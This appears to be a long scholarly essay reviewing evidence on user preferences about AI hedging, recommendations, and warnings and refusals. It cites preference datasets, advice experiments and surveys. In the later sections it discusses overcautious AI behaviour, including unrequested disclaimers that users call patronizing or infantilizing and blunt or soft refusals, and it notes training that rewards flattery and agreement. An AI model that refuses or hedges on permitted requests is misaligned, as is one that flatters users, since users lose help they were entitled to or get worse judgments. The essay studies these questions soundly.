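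To demonstrate a difference in values, a researcher would have to hold the rest of the calculation fixed. The two people would need to face the same question, with the same losses if the answer is wrong, the same ability to absorb those losses and the same difficulty checking the answer. They would have to trust the assistant equally, since someone who believes it is right 99% of the time is using a different p. They would also have to understand the hedge the same way, which is hard to ensure because people differ substantially in how much uncertainty they hear in hedging words, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025).

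A practical way to meet most of these conditions is to have both raters choose an answer for the same stranger. Suppose the stranger wants to know whether last night's rice is safe to eat. The researcher tells both raters how likely the rice is to be unsafe, how ill the stranger would be, and that throwing it away means going without lunch. If one rater still prefers "yes" and the other "probably", they may disagree about which risks are acceptable, either because they differ on how a night of sickness compares with a missed lunch or on how much a small chance of something bad should count.

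Whose losses go into L also depends partly on values. A landlord who asks how much notice a tenant must get may lose little from a wrong answer that makes the tenant lose their home. Two landlords with identical properties, contracts and bank balances can still differ over whether they want a hedge for the tenant's sake.

A third possibility, which the formula does not cover, is that some people think an assistant should never sound surer than it is, even when checking would be a waste of time. A museum visitor who holds this view will want the "probably" despite living round the corner, because they think an assistant owes its users candour whether or not it helps them avoid losses. Such views may be common, since Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of PRISM participants asked for truthfulness, although they meant different things by it.

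### What raters prefer

On average, raters in two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed favour definite answers. In HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly have a win rate 14 points lower, with length held constant. In a collection of Reddit comments, definitive, unqualified answers have a win rate 8 points higher.

The HH-RLHF result is hard to interpret because the feature combines honest doubt with evasion. Raters may have been happy with "I'm not sure, but probably Tuesday" and disliked only the responses that avoided the question. Raters also seldom suffer the consequences of a wrong answer. A crowdworker comparing two answers about a museum probably won't visit it, so L is close to zero, while a hedge still takes time to read. Under the formula, this rater should nearly always choose the definite answer, but might choose differently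 before a real trip. If so, preference data will understate how much hedging people want when a wrong answer would affect them. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid any expression of uncertainty, when the raters only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. They cite earlier findings that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident.

Definite answers are less popular in PRISM, where the conversations are more contentious. Responses that assert definitive opinions instead of staying neutral have a win rate 8 points lower, and those that decline to express any opinion on a controversial topic have one 14 points lower. The same person could consistently want definite answers about opening hours and hedged ones about religion, so the averages from different datasets do not show that Reddit users and PRISM participants have different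 values, or even different tastes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* that people showed "clear dislike when models admit their limits". They studied reactions to models that are now long out of date, so the finding is a poor guide to what people want from current assistants.

AI models that act as judges, by contrast, seem to prefer hedged answers. One sign of this is the surplus of hedges in the preferred responses of VLFeedback, the AI-rated image dataset. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more direct test. The researchers edited 96 answers about images, changing "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three judges (Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all gave the edited answers higher scores,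 by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages between 2.1 and 2.4. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result does not show how much the hedges contributed.

The researchers treat this as a bias, but some leniency towards hedges would be reasonable. The judges flagged more than half of the original answers as containing invented content, and a hedged mistake is milder than a flat one. It is more worrying that a model used 2.3 times as many hedges after being trained on the VLFeedback preferences. The increase came from the judges' ratings, and nobody had considered how much a mistake would harm a user or how much effort checking an answer would take. A developer who replaced human raters with AI judges might therefore get a more hesitant assistant without intending to. The contrast with HH-RLHF is only suggestive, however, because describing images is a different task from answering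 questions in a conversation.

### When an assistant gives no answer

An assistant can go further than hedging and decline to answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For each decision, participants picked an option, saw a message from an AI adviser and could then change their choice. Every decision had two good options, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

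One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial. On two randomly selected decisions in the middle of the experiment, this group saw only the message "No advice available." Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% accepted the later advice if the AI had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the other 340, acceptance was lower with abstention, at 68.1% compared with 73.4%, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted to abstention.

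Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort, arguing that people who trust their own judgment have to keep weighing it against the AI's and grow less willing to. The self-rated experts reported a lower mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), while the others reported no change. But the estimated effect through this burden was only 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall difference of 15, so other causes probably matter too.

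The experiment measured whether people took later advice, and they may have taken it even if they disliked being given none earlier. "No advice available" is also very different from "probably". Still, the result supports the objection that people react differently because of their circumstances. The same message affected people differently, and how much they thought they knew about finance predicted the difference. A value could also be involved, since people who consider themselves experts may feel more strongly that their money is their own business. Comparing people by self-rated expertise cannot separate the two explanations.

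### Whether good calibration settles it

One might reply that these disagreements would disappear if assistants were well calibrated. When a calibrated assistant calls claims 80% likely, about 80% of them turn out to be true. It could tell both museum visitors "95%" and let each decide what to do. The local would set off and the traveller would phone. On this view, hedging annoys people because assistants do it badly, and doing it well is an engineering problem.

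This is partly right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions to a joint task. When the researchers attached hedges to exactly the contributions that were wrong, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. Hardly anyone could object to such hedges, whatever their values. But the researchers could place them accurately only because they already knew the answers. When the system hedged based on its own uncertainty, it flagged 29 wrong contributions and 13 correct ones, and the hedges had no significant effect. Current models' hedges are often unreliable guides to their confidence, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). Better calibration would therefore remove some complaints.

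The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a version of this reply to Rudner in 1956. He objected that scientists cannot adjust their decisions to every use that people might make of a hypothesis. His solution, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, was that scientists should assess how probable a hypothesis is and refrain from accepting or rejecting it. That advice seems even better suited to an assistant, which often has no information about what a user stands to lose. MacGillivray (2019) similarly argues that in risk assessment, values belong in an explicit analysis of the decision, not in the weighing of evidence.

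Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. The answer is weak as it stands, because someone can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their confidence. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that arriving at a probability also involves choices, such as how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise a figure to give. For example, the museum's "95%" might account for the chance that the website is outdated but not for the chance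 of a strike.

Those choices are trivial for a trip to a museum but matter more in a long answer. A page about a medicine may contain fifty claims, each between 90% and 99% likely to be true. A percentage after every claim would make the page unreadable, so the assistant has to decide which doubts to mention, and a sensible decision depends on what would happen if each claim were wrong. Percentages also sound odd in conversation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

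The same paper shows why calibration cannot supply the threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that instruct a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

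q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A calibrated model can estimate q accurately, but somebody has to choose t. According to the paper, the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the group of users. If the instructions do not state a threshold, no model is best in general except one that is always correct.

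Until recently, models largely ignored thresholds of this sort. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found leading models "penalty-blind", meaning that penalties stated in the prompt had little effect on their answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) blame earlier failures to train a single model for the task partly on a standard step that rescales the rewards, which usually erased the difference between a large penalty and a small one. Without that step, and with some adjustments to keep training stable, a small model learned to respond to the user's target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is well short of 90%, but the result shows that fact and value can be separated in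 practice for this kind of hedging, with the developer working on the model's estimates of the odds and the user setting the threshold.

Most users will never state a threshold, so the developer still needs a default. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended value-free science by arguing that individual scientists need not weigh the consequences of error, because they follow their profession's standards, such as the 5% level of significance. But the profession may have made a value judgment when it set the standard. A developer also makes one by training an assistant with a single fixed penalty for errors, which in the words of He and colleagues "represents only one risk preference". A rule that drops the "probably" at 95% confidence is exactly right only when a mistake would be twenty times as bad for the user as checking the answer. People with less at stake will get some needless hedges, and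 those with more at stake will get some unhedged answers they should have checked.

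## Recommending an option or leaving the choice open

Suppose someone asks an assistant which of two flats to rent. The rent is the same, but one flat is ten minutes from work, and the other is fifty minutes away and has a second bedroom. The assistant could be certain of every fact in the listings and still have to choose between recommending a flat and leaving the choice open. The better flat depends on how much this person values a spare room compared with eighty fewer minutes of commuting a day.

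Hedging expresses uncertainty about facts, while deference here means leaving a decision to the user. The two can sound the same, as when an assistant says "it depends", but each can occur without the other. For example, an assistant that is unsure whether the journey takes forty minutes or sixty can still firmly recommend the nearer flat.

An assistant can answer the question in roughly four ways:

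| Reply | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | "The near flat saves you eighty minutes a day. The far one gives you a second bedroom." | The user, who does all the weighing |
| Options with a recommendation | The same, plus "I would take the near one." | The user, with an opinion to accept or reject |
| A recommendation alone | "Take the near one." | The assistant, unless the user objects |
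| A question back | "Would you use the second bedroom?" | Open until the next reply |

The user can ignore "Take the near one", but it leaves out the comparison they would need in order to disagree. Questions are harder to classify. "Would you use the second bedroom?" may only collect information for a recommendation, whereas "Which matters more to you, time or space?" leaves the weighing to the user. Conditional answers fall in between. "Take the far one if you often have guests, and otherwise the near one" recommends an option for each case without deciding what the user cares about.

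According to *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, a philosophical paper on medical decisions, it makes sense for novices to defer to experts on matters within the experts' competence. But that competence doesn't cover the novice's own preferences, such as how much a tenant advised by a surveyor about damp hates buses. Some professionals therefore treat withholding a recommendation as a duty, which genetic counsellors call nondirectiveness. In a survey of 35 Polish clinical geneticists for *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, 22 accepted exceptions, for instance where leaving the decision to the patient might end badly. The other 13 considered the principle absolute, so for them giving only options is an ethical matter, even if the patient doesn't see it that way.

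People who like "Take the near one" may hold opposite views about who should decide. Some like it because they feel treated as adults who can reject a blunt opinion, while others would rather somebody else decided. If the assistant offered to sign the lease, the first group would refuse and the second might accept. People who dislike the recommendation also have different reasons. Some object to being steered, and the 18% of PRISM participants who opposed AI that influences its users probably include many of them. Others merely doubt that the assistant knows enough about them.

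People's own explanations can be ambiguous in the same way. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation study in which participants said whether they preferred AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acts for them. The adviser was the most popular, preferred by 107 people (44%), while 47 preferred the delegate and 37 the coach. People cited trust and control among their reasons for preferring one of the three, but those who wanted none of them also gave these reasons. One of them wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own."

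### Six experiments on advisers who recommend

The most thorough evidence on how people react to recommendations comes from studies of human advisers. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments, five of them preregistered, with a total of 3,867 participants.

In the first experiment, people in Chicago parks imagined facing a very difficult choice between two medical procedures and asking their doctor what to do. The doctor told all of them that the procedures had different risks and that either could turn out well, then told half of them which procedure to choose and the other half that the choice was theirs. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 7. Later experiments varied this design, and the table gives the average ratings.

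| Study | Participants | New element | Helpfulness: choice left open / recommendation | Competence: choice left open / recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | Medical choice | 4.04 / 4.58 | 4.68 / 5.08 |
| 2 | 451 | Financial and workplace choices | 4.25 / 5.26 | 5.24 / 5.55 |
| 3 | 802 | One doctor alone | 4.82 / 5.57 | 5.42 / 5.62 |
| 3 | (same study) | Two doctors side by side | 4.96 / 5.86 | 5.32 / 5.88 |
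| 4 | 807 | Some patients do not ask for advice | 4.20 / 4.92 | 5.14 / 5.45 |
| 5 | 806 | Some advisers give extra guidance | 4.78 / 5.35 | 5.40 / 5.58 |
| 6 | 805 | Real raffles | No overall difference | No overall difference |

Outside Study 6, the only difference that isn't statistically significant is the one in competence when participants in Study 3 saw a single doctor. Participants were also more willing to return to an adviser who recommended an option, and they did not consider that adviser less ethical (5.15 against 5.08 in Study 1, a difference that could easily be chance). But when Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians which approach patients would prefer, their answers split about evenly.

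The averages conceal some disagreement. When participants in Study 3 compared two doctors directly, 67.5% chose the one who recommended a procedure and 32.5% chose the one who left the decision to the patient.

Study 5 tested whether advisers who leave the choice open just seem to make less effort. Some advisers described similar cases and what earlier clients had chosen, and then either helped the client decide or explained a recommendation. This guidance cut the helpfulness gap between advisers who recommended an option and those who didn't from 0.76 to 0.38 points. Advisers who gave guidance but no recommendation averaged 5.25 for helpfulness, slightly above the 5.07 for advisers who gave a recommendation but no guidance. The researchers did not test that difference, but it suggests that people can find a good explanation about as helpful as a recommendation.

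In Study 6, participants chose between two raffles with real prizes and small losses. They learned what was in each raffle and rated how difficult the choice felt. A fictitious expert then told them to pick whichever they were more comfortable with, and for half of them added a recommendation. Participants could pay the expert up to 10 cents. Those who found the choice hard rated the expert higher and paid more when they got a recommendation. Those who found it easy did not, and sometimes preferred the expert who left the choice to them. Ratings of the expert who gave a recommendation barely changed with difficulty, whereas ratings of the expert who gave none fell as the choice got harder. Learning whether they had won or lost did not detectably change how the two experts compared.

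Participants in the first five experiments were told that they were torn, so the results show what people want when a decision is hard. They may not apply when an assistant recommends a film to someone who already has one in mind.

### Whether a recommendation is paternalistic

Kassirer and colleagues describe their result as a preference for paternalism, by which they mean that an expert gives objective information and then an explicit recommendation based on the expert's own judgment. They distinguish this from restrictive or coercive paternalism and say they are not suggesting that people want the coercive kind.

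It also fits Dworkin's definition poorly, which requires interference without consent. In most of the experiments, the client consented by asking for advice. Study 4 removed the request for some participants, but they could still ignore the doctor. Some medical ethicists worry that patients yield to doctors so readily that even a recommendation could be coercive. Study 5 gives this worry some support, since more than nine in ten participants who received a recommendation said they would follow it. Still, people who follow advice they are free to reject have not had their choice overridden.

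Results are very different when "paternalistic" means restrictive. *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* reports nine experiments on aid that limits people's choices, such as banning certain foods instead of providing calorie counts. *The Paradox of Helping*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes related research in which participants chose between paternalistic and less paternalistic versions of policies meant to help people dress appropriately. They picked the paternalistic version 28% of the time for themselves, 38% for another employee and 65% for a child. People can therefore want a doctor's opinion and still oppose restrictions on themselves. It would be a misreading to cite the six experiments as evidence that users want paternalistic assistants.

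### Advice from people and advice from AI

All the advisers in those experiments were supposed to be human. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026) asked people how much guidance they wanted on health and finance from a human expert and from an AI system. According to the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, people preferred options plus a recommendation from the human but only the options from the AI. Wiesenfeld and Nov suggest that people assign different "normative roles" to the two, which would make this a value preference about who may advise whom. The post's explanation is that people see the two as differing in expertise and reliability. If so, many might welcome recommendations from an AI they trusted more.

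Evidence on whether people prefer human or AI advisers is mixed. MIT Sloan describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to an AI of comparable competence, so competence cannot fully explain the preference. But they preferred the AI when the researchers described it as more competent, or when the problem was embarrassing. These experiments tested whom people would consult, and someone who would rather consult a human might still want a recommendation when using an AI.

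People sometimes want recommendations from software, too. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), 77.9% of users preferred an app that gave them an activity to one that let them choose. The share was nearly the same whether their version had guided them or left them to explore. The adviser was also the favourite role in *Choose Your Agent*. In Wiesenfeld and Nov's study, by contrast, people overwhelmingly preferred to keep control. Stakes may explain much of the difference, since a breathing exercise is easy to skip and a pension plan is hard to reverse. The study's use of hypothetical scenarios may be another reason. Wiesenfeld and Nov observe that, despite this preference, many people use AI agents that make decisions for them.

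### Competence, effort and the wish to hand over a decision

Whether people prefer a recommendation or an open choice may have little to do with values. They may want a recommendation because it shows that the adviser is competent, or because it saves effort.

Perceived competence is at most part of the explanation. In the workplace scenario of Study 2, participants rated a senior colleague as equally competent with or without a recommendation (5.76 and 5.78), but they were more willing to return to the colleague who gave one (5.18 versus 4.45). Across the first two studies, perceived helpfulness accounted for more of this willingness than perceived competence did. People may also be poor judges of an adviser's competence. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and Sanz-Cruzado, 2025), 64 people consulted AI advisers about investments.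 They preferred advisers with an extroverted persona and were more satisfied with them, although these advisers gave worse advice. A developer who treats approval as a sign of competence could end up rewarding a confident manner.

Saved effort is a better explanation. It fits the findings that people favour recommendations when a choice is hard and that the gap shrinks when the adviser does more of the comparing. But comparing options is only part of the burden, and half the gap in helpfulness remained when advisers gave extra guidance. Kassirer and colleagues cite earlier findings that people often avoid having the power to decide in difficult and emotional situations, so some participants may have wanted to avoid the responsibility as well as the work.

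Wanting someone else to decide can be a context preference or a value preference. Someone who is exhausted on Friday evening and says "just pick one", but would insist on choosing on Saturday morning, has a context preference. Someone who thinks a doctor who knows the procedures should take on part of the decision has a view about who should decide, and would presumably apply it to other patients too. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

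So competence and effort could explain most of the average preference for recommendations. They don't explain as well why 32.5% saw both doctors side by side, were told that the decision was very difficult, and still chose the doctor who left it to them. The doctor who made a recommendation would have saved them effort and, on average, seemed more competent. Some of these participants may have answered carelessly or thought it more honest for a doctor not to recommend an option, and the experiment did not ask for their reasons. But a belief that such decisions belong to the patient would explain the choice well.

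### What raters reward

Preference datasets offer a rough view of the same disagreement among people who use AI. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that responses that give direct advice or content instead of asking clarifying questions have a win rate 7 points higher, with length held constant. In the same dataset, responses that avoid generic "tell me more" questions gain 4 points, and those with specific, actionable details, which can include targeted clarifying questions, gain 6. This suggests that the preference for direct answers comes more from a dislike of vague questions than from a dislike of being consulted. Clarifying questions are also at a disadvantage in this format because their benefit comes in the next reply, which raters haven't seen when they choose.

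In Community Alignment, responses that make the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances, instead of giving a definitive recommendation, have a win rate 1 point higher. This difference is probably not statistically significant, because 2 of the dataset's 31 features lack a significant relationship with raters' choices and only one other feature has an estimated effect closer to zero. Even if it is significant, it is too small to matter much.

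Raters can disagree about a feature even when its average effect is near zero. In Movva and colleagues' ranking, this feature is neither among the five most divisive nor among the five least divisive. Their model assumes that raters' individual effects follow a bell curve around the average. If that assumption holds, nearly as many raters lean against this framing as towards it, though most probably lean only a little.

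The feature also mixes deference with accuracy. One rater compared answers about the language level a job requires. The rater liked a response that gave one level for day-to-day work and a higher one for senior roles, and complained that another response was "too strict". Movva and colleagues list this as a match for the feature, but the rater wanted a correct account of how requirements vary, not deference to anyone's wishes.

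Such ratings come from people reading responses, who may want something different when they have to rely on the adviser. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared AI advisers that matched a participant's values in their reasoning, in the decision they recommended, or in both. When participants read the advice, they chose the adviser with matching reasoning 10.1% more often than the one with matching decisions. When they selected advisers for new tasks, some of which gave the AI more autonomy, that difference shrank by 9.7 percentage points. People seem to give less weight to an adviser's reasoning and more to its decisions when it may act for them.

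### When users approve of handing over too much

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to examine what happens when people hand decisions to an assistant in ordinary use. The study counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality were inaccurate, their value judgments were not authentically their own, or their actions did not fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to disempower, from none to severe.

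Two of its three scales deal with decisions:

- *Value judgments.* At the lowest level, the assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. At the moderate level, it becomes an arbiter of right and wrong. At the severe level, the user systematically leaves moral judgment to it.
- *Actions.* At the lowest level, the assistant helps clarify goals while the user stays in control. A question such as "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and a pattern of asking "what should I do" as moderate. At the severe level, the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

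The remaining scale covers false beliefs, such as delusions that the assistant confirms. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would miss it only when the human answered "severe".

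Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand on each scale, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate on one or more scales. Users did not seem to mind these conversations. Among conversations with user feedback, those rated moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline on all three scales.

The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what people want in the long run, but that the result could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some users regretted deferring. After sending messages the assistant had drafted, they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers detected actions that conflicted with a user's values in only 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate, since few people return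 to a chat to report regret.

The ratings don't show which explanation is right. They cover whole conversations, including what the user asked for, so they can't show whether the same user would have rated a less directive reply lower. The study also doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself. Under its definition, a person who hands over a choice and gets a result that fits their values has not been disempowered.

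Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry that assistants defer too much to users. They argue that training on immediate preferences rewards agreement, which teaches assistants to equate respecting autonomy with doing what the user says. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time not to overthink it. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of this reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation. *Position* proposes that developers offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Users could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it.

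Their case is stronger against flattery than against leaving choices open. They use "deference" to mean going along with the user, and most of their evidence is about assistants that agree too readily. An assistant that lists the drawbacks of both flats without recommending either is not flattering the user. They also cite a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve, which counts against recommendations at least as much as against deference. Kassirer and colleagues raise a related concern that frequent recommendations from human advisers might weaken people's ability to decide for themselves.

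Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that users choose the mode, see the reasons and can override the assistant, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their argument depends mostly on consent, since someone who selects the coach has agreed to be challenged. An unrequested challenge is as hard to classify as an unrequested warning, because the user can ignore either. Choosing the coach can also express a value that the user's later ratings contradict. For example, someone who wants an assistant to question their plans may still give it a thumbs-down the first time it does so.

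## Warnings and refusals

An assistant can interfere with a request by adding an unwanted warning to its answer, withholding part of the answer, or refusing. Each interferes more than the one before, in the sense that the user gets less of what they asked for. Suppose someone who lives in a flat asks how to knock down the wall between the kitchen and the living room. The assistant could explain the job and add a caveat about dust, explain how to check whether the wall holds up the ceiling but not how to demolish it, or refuse to help.

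A developer might train an assistant to take any of these steps in order to protect the user, other people or the company itself.

| Step | To protect the user | To protect others | To protect the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | "Wear a mask, because the dust can damage your lungs." | "The flat above may be resting on this wall." | "This is not professional advice." |
| Partial help | Explains the demolition but not how to move the live cables | Explains how to test whether the wall bears a load but not how to remove it | Describes the usual method but gives no opinion on this wall |
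| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that." | "I can't help with that." |

In Dworkin's sense, a warning or refusal can be paternalistic only if it is meant to protect the user. A developer that withholds a method to protect the user's neighbours or to avoid a lawsuit is not being paternalistic. If the developer is avoiding a lawsuit, the user may still have good reason to complain that the company put its own interests first.

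In practice the motives overlap, and users often have to guess at them. A caveat usually shows whom it is meant to protect, but "I can't help with that" reads the same in all three cases. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, draws on interviews with six people who use AI for such support and ten mental health professionals. One user called blunt refusals "corporate". One professional thought that telling people about an AI's limits in advance "protects the person who created it and the person using it". In *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, a forum post, a frustrated Claude user suggests that what looks like care may be a "projection of institutional risk aversion".

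Users don't always resent an AI more when it interferes more. Another user in Tang and colleagues' study preferred blunt refusals because they are "easy to identify", whereas soft refusals change the subject while seeming to continue the conversation. Partial help can be worse than a refusal if the user doesn't know that anything is missing. For example, someone who follows demolition instructions that don't mention the cables is in more danger than someone who got no instructions.

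### Whether a warning can be paternalistic

Paternalism requires interference, and a caveat does not seem to interfere with anything. A user who is warned before knocking down a wall can still knock it down. If anything, a true and relevant warning makes them better able to decide, because they know more about the risks.

Some warnings do interfere with the user's decision. A warning that exaggerates the danger works by giving the user a false belief, and one repeated in every reply until the user gives up is closer to nagging than informing. But people also object to warnings that are accurate, brief and easy to skip. A small calculation helps show what their objection could be.

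Suppose 10,000 people read an answer about home repairs that includes a warning. The warning takes each of them five seconds to read, and it prevents two injuries. Together they spend about 14 hours reading it, or seven hours for each injury prevented. Few people would think that too long to spend preventing a broken wrist. A reader at average risk spends five seconds for a 1 in 5,000 chance of avoiding an injury, which is worthwhile for anyone who would give up seven hours to avoid the injury for certain.

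Someone who accepts these numbers and still objects must be objecting to something other than the total time. A builder might have a context preference, because builders already know about the danger and the five seconds spent reading don't make them safer. Someone else might worry that people who see fifty warnings a day will stop reading them and miss the one that matters. That worry is a doubt about the numbers, since unread warnings don't prevent injuries.

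But a reader at average risk, who agrees that the warning works, may still resent being treated as incapable. They could resent it even if the warning took no time to read, and could believe that nobody should address adults like that. This would be a value preference. "Paternalism" is not quite the right word for what they dislike, because the developer has not overridden anyone's choice, but the developer seems to share the paternalist's low opinion of people's ability to look after themselves.

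The objection is much weaker if the two people who escape injury are neighbours, because a right to take one's own risks does not include a right not to hear about risks to other people.

### When warnings seem patronizing

Complaints about warnings often depend on the stakes. Huang (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 US caregivers to judge GPT-4o's answers to questions about common childhood infections. Each caregiver saw two answers, in different styles, to each of three questions and wrote what they liked and disliked.

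Disclaimers came up in 23 of 443 positive comments and 18 of 415 negative ones. Caregivers often welcomed advice to consult a doctor when an answer dealt with treatment, dosage or possibly serious symptoms, and some called it "responsible". They tended to find the same advice redundant or even "patronizing" when an answer only gave basic facts. One caregiver wrote that routine disclaimers "reduce confidence in the advice" because they make every answer seem equally uncertain, whatever the real risk.

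These numbers are small, and Huang did not test pairs of answers that differed only in the disclaimer. Still, the pattern looks like a context preference, because the same parent could easily want a disclaimer about a dose of medicine but not about how colds spread. The caregivers wanted specific warnings instead of general ones. Many complained that answers did not tell them what to do next or how urgent the problem was, and several wanted to know which symptoms meant they should see a doctor. Most of the warnings protected the child rather than the caregiver reading them, so even the unwelcome ones were not strictly paternalistic.

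One user in Tang and colleagues' study gave a reason that sounds more like a value. He had mentioned to an AI that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He called such advice "infantilizing" because he obviously knew he could see a doctor. He made the same complaint about the labels on headache pills that tell people to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than three days. The AI had also cut short a conversation he was enjoying, which could explain some of his annoyance, but pill labels don't interrupt a conversation, so he seems to object to the warning itself.

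### What people say about guardrails

The written answers in PRISM give some of the reasons that votes do not record. The survey asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should behave and what they did not want to see. The question did not mention guardrails, so the answers show what came to mind, and participants who did not bring up guardrails may still care about them.

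To analyse the answers, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adapted a list of about fifty values from ValueCompass, a framework based on psychological research into basic human values. One researcher read every answer and marked whether the participant wanted each value, rejected it, had mixed views or did not mention it. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and an AI model coded all of them. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 between the two people and 0.51 between the first researcher and the model. The first researcher had seen the model's results before coding the answers herself, so the figure for the two people is the better guide to reliability.

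Of the 162 participants who mentioned guardrails, 106 (65%) were in favour, 18 (11%) had mixed feelings and 38 (23%) were against. With so few answers, the true level of opposition could be anywhere between about 17% and 30% from sampling error alone, and another coder might have sorted some answers differently.

Supporters mostly wanted to prevent harm. Their reasons resembled those of participants who asked for safety in general, such as keeping content suitable for children and not encouraging self-harm. One participant in that wider group wrote, "Don't help terrorists". Opponents wanted the truth even if "it hurts", described AI answers as "watered down" and saw guardrails as censorship. Some thought the answers were too cautious about offending people.

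The participants with mixed feelings had more practical complaints, for example that a model had flagged their own fiction as harmful. Many wanted to be able to override a guardrail after seeing a warning, which would turn a refusal into a caveat. *The Virtual Mother-in-Law* takes a similar position. It accepts refusals that prevent violence or crime, but calls a refusal to discuss an idea "epistemic paternalism" and favours an assistant that flags its concerns and carries on. But one commenter who tried to reproduce the problem by switching from growing peppers to astrology thought the conversation went well.

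Opponents of guardrails do not seem to be against safety. In the same set of answers, 319 participants wanted AI to keep people free from danger, and nobody wanted the opposite. People therefore seem to agree on the aim but disagree about what counts as harm, how much risk is acceptable and who should judge. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the tension "ultimately moral, not empirical".

Preferences about warnings and refusals mostly reflect values, but some also depend on factual beliefs. Whether a model has mistaken a short story for a threat is an empirical question, and someone who believes that guardrails prevent very little harm might change their mind if shown evidence. The category is also broad, covering political correctness and content moderation as well as guardrails, so a participant who dislikes political correctness may still be happy for an assistant to refuse to help with a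 bomb.

It is also unclear what the 18% of participants who opposed AI influence think about warnings. A warning is an attempt to influence someone, but many of these participants were asking for political neutrality, and a person can want an impartial assistant and still want to be told that two medicines are dangerous together.

Participants also attached conditions to their wishes, often distinguishing what AI should do by default from what it may do on request. One wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested". Others set absolute rules, which could conflict. One wrote that AI should "never refuse to discuss a certain topic", and another that it should never recommend anything illegal.

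A choice between two responses cannot record such conditions. Suppose one rater wants guardrails always on, and another wants them on by default but thinks adults should be able to turn them off. If they compare a guarded and an unguarded answer to the same ordinary question, both will pick the guarded one, so the dataset will show them agreeing even though they disagree about who should control the guardrails.

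### How refusals do in votes

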